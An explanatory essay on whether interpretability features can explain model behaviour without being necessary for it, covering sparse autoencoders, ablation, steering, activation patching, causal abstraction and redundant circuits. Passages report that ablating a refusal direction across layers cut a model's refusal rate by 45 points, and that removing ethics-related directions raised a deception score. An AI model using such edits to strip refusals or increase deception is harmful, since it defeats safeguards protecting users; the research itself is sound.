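# Can an interpretability feature explain a model's behaviour without being necessary for it?

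## What is a feature, and what does it mean to say that it explains a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the internal processes that produce its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure but not the processes the network learns from it, so researchers study the network's internal activity. Many of them look for *features*, which are patterns in that activity that they associate with some property of the input, such as a name, a language or a sentiment. A typical finding is that a particular feature explains why the model behaves in a certain way. The usual evidence is that the feature is active when the behaviour occurs and that strengthening it makes the behaviour more likely.

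A feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, passes both of these tests but fails a third. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found that it is more active on films, players, songs and cities about which the model gets every question wrong, and they linked it to the model answering that it does not know. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) first strengthened the feature on 400 questions about unfamiliar entities, which raised the share of answers in which the model declined to give a fact from 33% to 79%. They then used 148 matched pairs of questions, on which the model declined about 28 percentage points more often when the entity was unfamiliar than when it was familiar. On each unfamiliar question, they set the feature to its value on the familiar partner, which should close the gap if declining depends on the feature. The gap shrank by 7%, or about three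 answers in 148, and the margin of error included zero.

Che and Li tested a different kind of feature for the same contrast in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and removing it also closed 7% of the gap. But copying its value from an unfamiliar question into a familiar one transferred 89% of the gap, compared with 12% for the Gemma feature. Removing either feature closed the same share of the gap, even though the Llama feature is almost sufficient to produce the behaviour and the Gemma feature is far from it.

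Researchers disagree about what it means when removing a feature doesn't change the behaviour it is associated with. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi (2026) studied a feature of the older model GPT-2 small that is almost inactive except when a sentence is about handing someone "the keys", a case in which the model fails 93% of the time. Setting the feature to zero on 45 such sentences did not help (accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%), and Moghadasi concluded that the feature was merely correlated with the failure. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, also reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the associated behaviour. But it argues that the test is at fault, because other features may carry the same information and the model can derive it again from another word in the text. It is therefore unclear what it means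 to say that a feature explains a behaviour that continues without it, and whether such a claim can be true.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and the numbers at any point along the way are the model's *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not replace the list it receives. It adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step roughly as follows:

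h(layer) = h(previous layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms the information at each position. The running total h is called the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to it, what an early layer adds can remain available to all later layers, and several components can add nearly the same information.

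A neuron, a single number in the activations, is often a poor unit for taking such a system apart, even though it is the obvious choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that researchers found single neurons responding to several unrelated things (polysemanticity), and that attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention step, were no better. One proposed reason is *superposition*. The stream in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per token, and text probably has far more properties worth tracking. A network can still represent them if each property has its own *direction*, a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers, instead of its own number. Only 2,304 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many more can be nearly so and interfere only a little. The strength of a property on a given token is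 then the projection of the activations onto its direction.

This is a working hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, and that some representations are not linear.

### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest way to obtain a direction is to choose the property first. Researchers then take the difference between the average activations on prompts that have the property and on prompts that lack it. Che and Li's Llama feature is a direction obtained this way.

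A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no property chosen in advance. It is a second, auxiliary network. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the activations h from one place, and train the SAE to rewrite each h as a sum of a few items from a large stock:

z = ReLU(W·h + b)

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + c

The first line is the encoder. It turns h into n numbers, the *latents*, and the function ReLU sets every negative one to zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own fixed direction d and adds up the results; b and c are constants that the SAE learns. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the text:

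‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, which pushes most latents to exactly zero on any given token, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up for that sparsity. Newer versions keep only the k largest latents, or give each latent its own threshold. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined SAEs for Gemma 2 2B that have 16,384 latents for each layer. The unknown-entity feature is latent 11,898 at layer 15.

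The training objective doesn't refer to meaning, so researchers assign a meaning to a latent afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Cho and colleagues chose latents that respond to one word and its variants because the right label for these is hardly in doubt, whereas most latents are harder to label.

An SAE is also not part of the model it describes. The model's later layers take in the stream, not the latents, and when researchers edit a latent, the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in the stream. Even when an SAE reconstructs the activations closely, its clearly labelled features may not cover much of the activity. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small SAE on GPT-2 small that accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the activations at one point in the model. The fifteen latents that tracked the names in the task accounted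 for 31%.

### The carrier and the property

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean something inside the network, such as a latent or a direction, or the thing in the world or the text that this internal item stands for, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two using a distinction borrowed from the philosophy of mind. The *vehicle* is the internal state whose function is to encode something, and the *content* is what it encodes. For example, latent 11,898 is a vehicle, and its proposed content is that the entity is unfamiliar.

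The distinction matters for removal experiments because they remove vehicles. If a second vehicle carries the same content, the model may still use that content after the first is removed. Che and Li, for example, also fitted a direction for the same layer of Gemma, by subtracting averages over a separate set of entities, and tested it on the same 148 pairs. Removing that direction closed 61% of the gap, while removing the latent had closed 7%. The model may therefore rely on a sign that the entity is unfamiliar without relying on latent 11,898.

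Content is also the part researchers are more likely to get wrong, because they have to interpret examples to identify it. For example, the GPT-2 feature that responded to sentences about handing over the keys has the label "cryptographic keys" in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents.

In the vehicle sense, a feature is a direction or learned unit in a network's internal activity that researchers associate with a property of the input or with an operation. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a feature's activity must both predict the concept and be causally relevant to its presence or expression. That is a reasonable standard for a finished claim, but as a definition it means that calling something a feature already assumes the causal relevance that experiments are meant to test.

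### Measuring a behaviour and intervening on it

Researchers need a finer measure than the model's answer to detect small effects. A common test sentence for GPT-2 small is "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The model assigns every candidate word a score, or *logit*, and the *logit difference* is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "Tom". Munigety measured an average logit difference of 3.73 on sentences of this form, or odds of roughly 42 to 1 in favour of the right name. An intervention can lower the logit difference considerably without changing the answer.

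*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. For a single SAE latent, researchers subtract its term from the stream:

h′ = h − zᵢdᵢ

This is zero ablation, a fairly natural edit for a latent, since most latents are at zero most of the time. When Cho and colleagues zero-ablated their single-word latents, the model's score for the relevant word fell in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. For a direction or an attention head, zero may never occur in ordinary use, so researchers often substitute an average over many inputs (mean ablation) or the value from another input (replacement). The extent of the edit can matter more than the choice of value. Che and Li studied a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. At one layer and one token, setting it to zero lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, and setting it to its average on answered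 requests lowered it by 6. Ablating it at every layer and every token lowered the rate by 45 points.

In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy an activation from one run into the other. With the sentence above, they might run a version with different names, copy in the output of one attention head from the Mary-and-Tom run, and measure how far the logit difference moves back towards its original value. Munigety found that one head in layer 9 alone restored 102% of the difference. The edits in the Gemma and Llama cases are also patches, but they change only the value of a single feature.

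*Steering* adds instead of taking away. Researchers pick a direction d and a strength α and change the stream to

h′ = h + αd

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAE tools for the Qwen family of models, uses this kind of steering to strengthen a feature or, with a negative α, to suppress it. The formula does not limit α to values that occur naturally. The steering that took Gemma from 33% to 79% added a vector about twice as long as the stream. When Che and Li set the latent only to the upper end of its ordinary range, at the token that names the entity, the model declined 1.5 points more often, which is within the margin of error. When they set it to the value that steering reaches, at the same token, the model declined 12 points more often.

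### Necessary, sufficient and explanatory

A feature is *necessary* for a behaviour, under stated conditions, if the behaviour would not have occurred without it. It is *sufficient*, against a stated background, if its presence brings the behaviour about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, ties each to an experiment. Ablation suggests necessity on the inputs tested, and steering suggests sufficiency in a context. Researchers do not always distinguish the two. Moghadasi concluded that the keys feature is "not a sufficient cause", but zeroing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the failure, not whether it is sufficient to produce one.

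A feature can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. Munigety removed single name-tracking features from GPT-2 small and found that each removal lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average on sentences where the feature's own name was the answer, and had little effect on other sentences. A drop of that size about halves the odds of "Mary" over "Tom", but at odds of about 20 to 1 the model still answers "Mary". When fifteen of the features were removed together, the model was still right on 98% of sentences. That figure is less striking than it looks because the features respond to particular names, so any one sentence loses little more than the feature for its own answer.

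Following the philosophical literature, Williams and colleagues describe a *mechanistic explanation* as an account of the entities and activities that, organised in a certain way, produce or maintain a phenomenon. The explanation must first state the phenomenon, for example that GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once over the name that occurs twice. The entities, or parts, might be attention heads and features, with activities such as copying a name forward or suppressing a repeated one. Their organisation is the order in which they act and the connections by which one part's output becomes another's input. Explaining the preference by a feature, in this sense, means identifying the feature as one of those parts and saying what it does there. This is a claim about how the model produced its answer on that occasion, whereas an ablation shows what the model does once the part is gone.

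## What does it take to show that a feature has a role in a behaviour?

In a mechanistic explanation, a feature performs a particular operation that helps produce the behaviour, such as copying a name or holding an intermediate result. Researchers often use much the same words to make weaker claims, such as that they can decode a property from the activations, that the model uses the property, or that changing the feature changes the output. Showing that the feature performs a particular operation takes further evidence.

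### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers usually test whether activations carry information about a property by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse a request, refusal is *decodable* from that layer. This shows that the information is available to the probe, but later layers may not use it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to the same problem in neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Language models can likewise encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require.

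Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a model uses information by removing or changing it and checking whether later activations or the behaviour change as expected. The same experiment is therefore often used to show both that the model uses a feature and that changing the feature changes the output. But either can be true without the other. A later layer may use a feature whose effect is too small to change the answer. Editing a feature can also change the output even when the model hardly relies on that feature, as seems to be the case for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B.

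### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs according to the evidence they need. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply this ladder to interpretability, using refusal as their example. Here h stands for the activations at some layer and y for whether the model refuses.

On the first rung, *association*, the question is whether the activations predict refusal:

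p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

A positive answer means that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both h and the decision to refuse.

On the second rung, *intervention*, researchers replace h with a value h̃ of their choosing, let the rest of the model run, and compare the refusal rate with the usual one:

p(y | do(h := h̃)) ≠ p(y)

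The "do" marks a value that someone set rather than observed. A difference shows that intervening at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse).

The third rung, *counterfactual*, concerns a single case. For example, if the model complied with a harmful prompt x₀, researchers ask what change to its activations would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run and may not generalise.

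Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence from one rung cannot support a claim on a higher one. They put necessity on the third rung because it concerns what the model would have done on a given input without the feature. Unlike a doctor, who can't give the same patient both treatments at the same moment, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the feature and compare the outputs. But the researcher still has to specify what stays fixed in the second run, such as whether later layers may respond to the edit, and the answer can depend on that choice.

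### How often the wording goes beyond the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and assigned each claim two rungs, one for what its method can establish and one for what its wording implies. They counted "predicts" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main annotations under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims using a fixed prompt.

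Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% had a gap. Most gaps were of one rung, typically a patching result that the paper described with a word such as "performs" or "encodes". Excluding gaps that depend only on conventional phrasing lowers the rate to 47%. The rate varied more with the annotator, from 34% to 66% across the seven models, and Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in only 42% of claims when given the fixed prompt.

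The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Agreement was 0.66 for the rung of the method, 0.56 for the rung of the wording, and only 0.11 for the annotators' confidence in their own classifications. In the main annotations, average confidence fell from 4.9 out of 5 for claims without a gap to 4.0 for claims with a two-rung gap. Large gaps may be harder to judge, but because agreement on confidence was so low, the fall may only reflect how one model rates its confidence.

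The paper is also inconsistent about the word "encodes", and this affects its result. Its annotation guide treats the word as a counterfactual claim, but its checklist for other researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association, and on that reading some of the gaps would disappear. The study suggests that papers often use words that readers can take to mean more than the experiment showed. Joshi and colleagues say that the rate is not evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

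### Causal relevance and causal role

A component is *causally relevant* to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its *causal role* is the operation it performs. Hu and colleagues argue that an intervention can show that a component is relevant without showing which of several possible roles it has, and they give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song immediately, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that the region connects to, so the immediate effect does not show that the region is needed for singing.

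To identify a role, researchers have to state the operation and derive predictions from it that competing accounts do not share. Hu and colleagues list what these should cover:

- where and when the effect should appear
- which later quantities should change, and in what way
- which quantities should stay roughly the same

In GPT-2 small, patching in the output of one attention head alone restored the model's preference for "Mary" over "Tom". The head might copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, or it might pass on a signal that the answer is the name that comes first, which later heads then look up. Either would restore the preference. To test which is right, a researcher could patch in the head's output from a sentence in which "Anna" comes first. If the head copies names, the model should now favour "Anna", and if it signals a position, the model should still favour "Mary".

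Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, turn this kind of test into a formal standard. The researcher writes the proposed computation as a small causal model H and says which parts of the network L correspond to each of its variables. One map, τ, translates states of the network into states of the small model, and another, ω, translates interventions. The network implements the computation if, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

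τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

This means that editing the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the edit and then running the small model with it. This relation is called *causal abstraction*.

Their example is a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. In the small model, one variable records whether the first two inputs are equal, a second records whether the last two are equal, and the output compares these two results. In the network, the first comparison takes two units, which compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The units have the same value exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair together plays the role of the first variable. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, setting the first unit to zero changes nothing, because it is already zero and the second unit is 1. The first unit still has a part in the comparison, because setting it to zero when x₁ is 1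 and x₂ is 0 makes the inputs appear equal.

Even a perfect match may not show which operation a part performs. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes the final result from all four inputs and has no part that compares the last two. Relabelling its variables one-to-one turns it into the first circuit, if the researcher allows more complicated interventions. A claim about a role therefore depends on how the researcher divides the system into parts and which edits count as changing one part.

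A feature can also have a consistent role without having a consistent effect on the output. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Some latents were "value-like", tied to fixed information such as the country a city is in, and others were "pointer-like", associated with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Few latents of either kind changed the logits in one consistent direction, and the effects of the pointer-like ones were mostly scattered. A feature that helps with copying should have scattered effects, since the word to copy is different each time, but so could a feature with no coherent role. Hoang and colleagues chose the pointer-like latents because they were active during the tasks,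 so the scattered effects alone do not show what these latents do.

### A role claim in a large model

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) claims that a family of directions in Anthropic's Claude models works like the shared store described by global workspace theory. According to that theory, information in the human brain becomes conscious when it enters a store that many specialised processes can read. In Claude, the paper claims, a small part of the activations holds the concepts that the model can report and reason with, while routine processing takes place outside it. The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

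To find these directions, they calculated how a small change to the activations at layer ℓ and token t changes the final activations at the same and later tokens t′:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average is taken over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining it with the matrix that turns final activations into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Each direction, on average, makes the model more likely to output its token, either now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

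The experimenters chose the directions for their effect on the output, so it is unsurprising that editing them changes what the model says. Tests on concepts that the model uses but does not say are more informative. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the direction for "spider" active in its middle layers. When the experimenters swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such questions, swapping the concept produced the matching answer 70% of the time. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, which is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some of the direction for "8".

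If the directions form a shared store, different processes should be able to read the same one. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each as if the prompt had named China. But the swap produced the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It failed mostly where the original concept's direction was only weakly active, and especially with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the store, or the method may have found the wrong directions for them.

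The claim also predicts which behaviours should stay the same when the feature is changed. On passages written in Spanish, the direction for "Spanish" was active at similar rates whether the model was naming the language, naming a famous author who wrote in it, continuing the text or detecting a switch to another language. Replacing it with the direction for "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the text in Spanish and still detected a French sentence. The language was decodable in all four tasks, but the swap affected only two of them. A failed swap does not show that the model does not use the direction when it continues the text, because other directions may carry enough information about the language to outweigh it.

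In a broader test, the experimenters removed the ten most active directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Even the heaviest version barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage, but it reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that require an unstated intermediate step. Performance on summarising, translation and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, which fits the idea that the J-space holds intermediate results.

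These experiments go well beyond showing causal relevance, because the proposed role predicts both what should change and what should not. The weak point is the division between flexible and automatic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues cannot say in advance whether a given task is flexible or automatic, and they suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive the removal by definition.

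*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a replication attempt by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He and two collaborators repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a weaker model. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. But the experiments on poetry and multi-step arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimenter error or the model's limits. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects the questions were too easy, since a model can get from France to Paris without a separate step. The evidence that the directions hold intermediate results is therefore stronger for Claude than for models in general.

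### Two senses of function

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a part to have a function, and the two main accounts apply differently to trained networks. In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system. Pumping is a function of the heart because it helps explain how the body circulates blood. On this account, a part's function depends on which capacity we want to explain. Making a sound is also a function of the heart if we want to explain how the body lets a doctor detect disease by listening. Critics find this account too permissive.

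On the other account, a part's function depends on why the part is there. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X being there. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this into the theory of *selected effects*, in which a trait's function is the effect natural selection favoured it for. On this theory, the heart's sound is a side effect, and a heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping.

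A trained feature can have a function in Cummins's sense. The "spider" direction contributes to the model's capacity to answer the question about legs, and the swap is evidence of that. It is less clear whether a feature can have a selected effect. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so the weights that produce and read a feature may well exist because they improved the model's predictions, which is close to Wright's formula. But training adjusts a single network, unlike natural selection, which acts on a population whose members reproduce at different rates. A selected effect is even harder to attribute to an SAE latent, because the SAE's own training determines the latent's direction. Experiments on a finished model also provide no direct evidence of why training produced a feature.

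An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how a feature can have a function in one sense but not the other. They trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. They did not train its behaviour in uninterrupted conversations, but that behaviour improved anyway, and directions for words such as "honest" became active. Removing 63 directions related to ethics raised the model's score on a deception benchmark from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed part of the improvement. These directions therefore contribute to honest behaviour, which gives them a function in Cummins's sense. But the training rewarded stating principles, so on the selected-effects account the honest behaviour looks more like a side effect.

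Neither sense implies that the part is necessary. Each kidney helps filter the blood, and natural selection favoured kidneys for doing so, but people can live with only one. In Cummins's sense, two features that do the same thing can both contribute to a capacity. A selected effect depends on the past, and a feature that once improved the model's predictions may since have become redundant. The error signal in training moves a weight only if a small change to that weight would alter the error. A feature that training built up for its effect must therefore have made some difference at some point, but that difference need not have decided whether the behaviour occurred.

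## What does removing or inserting a feature show?

Researchers can test whether a feature affects a behaviour by removing the feature from a run where the behaviour occurs, or by inserting it into a run where the behaviour does not occur. The two tests can give opposite results for the same feature, because each result also depends on the activity of the other features.

### Two features and one answer

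Suppose two features, A and B, influence whether a model completes a sentence with "Mary" or "Tom". Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and both are present on the prompt. L is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "Tom", so the model prefers "Mary" when L is above zero. The table gives L for three ways the features might combine.

| How A and B combine | Both present | A removed | Both removed | A alone |
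|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices: L = 4·max(A, B) − 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Both needed: L = 4·min(A, B) − 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Additive: L = 2A + 2B − 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

If either A or B is enough to keep L at 2, removing only one of them leaves L unchanged. A researcher who removes one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers L to −2. Inserting a feature does show its effect, because adding either one to a run that has neither raises L from −2 to 2.

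If the model needs both features, removing either one changes its behaviour, but inserting only one does not. Removing A lowers L from 2 to −2, but adding A to a run that has neither feature leaves L at −2, because B is still missing.

In the additive case, both tests change L by 2. But the model still answers "Mary" after A is removed, so a researcher who records only the answer would see no effect, even though the odds in favour of "Mary" drop from about 20 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

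The additive case gives the same answers as the case in which either feature suffices. The match depends on how much other support the answer has. If the constant in the formula were −3 instead of −1, L would be 1 with both features and −1 with only one. Each feature would still add 2 to L, but the answer would need both.

### Noising and denoising

Researchers often run these tests with activation patching. They choose a *clean* prompt, where the behaviour occurs, and a similar *corrupted* prompt, where it does not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two directions for the patch. *Noising* copies activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain the behaviour. *Denoising* copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, and tests whether those activations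 are sufficient to restore it. In the table, noising A is the step from "both present" to "A removed", and denoising A is the step from "both removed" to "A alone".

The table gives two reasons to read noising results with caution. A drop in L shows that a feature contributes, but the model may still give the same answer without it. If noising has no effect, the feature may still be one of several that could each produce the answer on their own.

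A successful denoising patch can also make a component look more self-sufficient than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, but denoising the head alone does not. The neuron's clean value was computed using the head's output, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the head is unnecessary.

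### Overdetermination and preemption

Now suppose that B is a backup that is present only when A is absent (B = 1 − A), and that either feature alone is enough to keep L at 2. On the prompt, A is 1, B is 0 and L is 2. If a researcher removes A and lets B change, B rises to 1 and L stays at 2. If the researcher instead holds B at its observed value of 0, removing A lowers L to −2. Ordinary removal therefore shows no effect, even though A is the only one of the two features active in the unaltered run.

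Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall to separate this case from the one in which both features are active. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once and each would have broken it on its own, the breaking is *overdetermined*. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, Suzy's throw *preempts* Billy's. Either way, the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw. Philosophers disagree about how a definition of cause should handle such cases, but Mueller argues that methods that test one component at a time will systematically miss some of the causes.

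He suggests that preemption is the easier of the two to detect, because ablating the first cause reveals that cause, and searching again with it ablated reveals the backup. The first step works only if the backup is incomplete. In the example above, B makes up for the whole loss, so removing A alone reveals neither feature. Heimersheim and Nanda report that backups in real models usually restore only part of the lost effect. The original component is then still detectable, but looks less important than it was.

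With overdetermination, researchers don't know where to begin the second search. Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impossible, since 12 neurons have 4,096 subsets and 40 have more than a trillion. Mueller recommends inserting activity into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and searching over sets of components where that is computationally feasible. He argues that missing a few causes could matter even in a large network, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers could therefore miss whole classes of features.

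### When dependence does not carry through a chain

Tests on the output can also miss a feature that acts early in a chain. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not *transitive*. C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

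The same thing can happen with two features, C and D, where C switches D on and

L = 2D − 2C + 1

With C and D both present, L is 1. Removing D alone lowers L to −1, so the answer depends on D. Removing C also switches off D, and L stays at 1. Such exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation could still reduce an early feature's measured effect below the threshold at which researchers include it in a circuit (the parts of the network that carry out a task).

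Mueller draws on the computer scientist Joseph Halpern for two conditions that together guarantee that if D depends on C and the output depends on D, then the output depends on C. The conditions are that C can bring about every value D can take, and that every path from C to the output passes through D. Mueller expects networks to rarely meet these conditions, because many routes lead from one layer to the next. Every path does pass through the whole residual stream at the end of a layer, but the whole stream is too coarse to interpret.

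His case study concerns Pythia 70M, a small open language model. Given a list with items numbered 1, 2 and 3, the model predicts "4". Marks and colleagues had earlier searched for the SAE features behind this behaviour by measuring the features' effects on the output. They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but their circuit contained nothing that fed into that feature, so it was unclear how the model recognised the sequence.

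Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the activation of the layer-3 succession feature instead of on the output. This time he found a chain of features. Those in the earliest layer respond to particular numbers, those in the next layer to runs of numbers in any order, and those in the layer after that to increasing runs. Another chain starts from commas and leads to features for comma-separated lists of numbers. These chains show how the succession feature becomes active and that it responds mainly to numbers, which the original circuit could not show.

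This is one feature in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The search also turned up features for numbered citations, which may only reflect the texts he used. But the case suggests that some features belong in an explanation even if they fail a test on the output, because they can explain how a later feature that does affect the output gets its value.

### Gates in trained networks

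In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He wrote that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each remains detectable. Later studies have looked more directly at how components combine.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the connections in a circuit into three kinds of gate, which match the rows of the table. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Noising can miss inputs to OR gates and denoising can miss inputs to AND gates, but each finds all the inputs to the other two kinds. A connection therefore counts as AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

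They applied this to GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and Tom. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections of the same kind and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing one AND connection had about the same effect as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is weak evidence because the method classifies connections as OR when noising fails to detect them.

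OR gates almost always joined attention heads to which earlier work had assigned the same function, whereas AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This suggests that GPT-2 small contains interchangeable routes. The experiment does not show whether those routes are active at the same time, as overdetermination requires, or whether some are backups. It also does not show how common they are, because the proportions of each gate type changed with the search method. Greedy search found similar numbers of all three types, while a method that learns which connections to keep found mostly ADDER connections. ADDER gates also contributed the most to the output, as Mueller expected.

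OR gates also explain why two searches can return different circuits for the same behaviour. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to reproduce the behaviour, so a search for the smallest circuit will discard the others. Which input it keeps can depend on the search order or the random starting point. Chen and colleagues found that circuits built from noising and denoising together varied less between runs, and that removing them damaged performance more than removing circuits of the same size built from noising alone.

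Researchers can test every combination of neurons if the group is small. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 neurons in three small models. The questions took two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from a question that asks only for the main character. Replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer ("Simba") in 28 of 32 cases across the three models. Replacing 12 random neurons' values never had this effect.

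Often, fewer than all 12 neurons were enough to change the model's preference. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that did so had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the preference. Yavuz concludes that in these cases the group of 12 is not a single indispensable unit.

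Overwriting either subset can shift the model's answer to "Simba", so neither subset is necessary for that shift. But if overwriting either one makes the model stop preferring "Scar", then both subsets had to keep their original values for the model to prefer "Scar". The subsets act as an OR gate for "Simba" and an AND gate for "Scar", so whether a subset counts as necessary or sufficient can depend on which answer researchers set out to explain.

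The neurons also behaved less like gates than this result suggests. The effect of a subset was about 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs interacted strongly. Contributions that roughly add up can still produce several sufficient subsets if the model is close to changing its answer. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with an original margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

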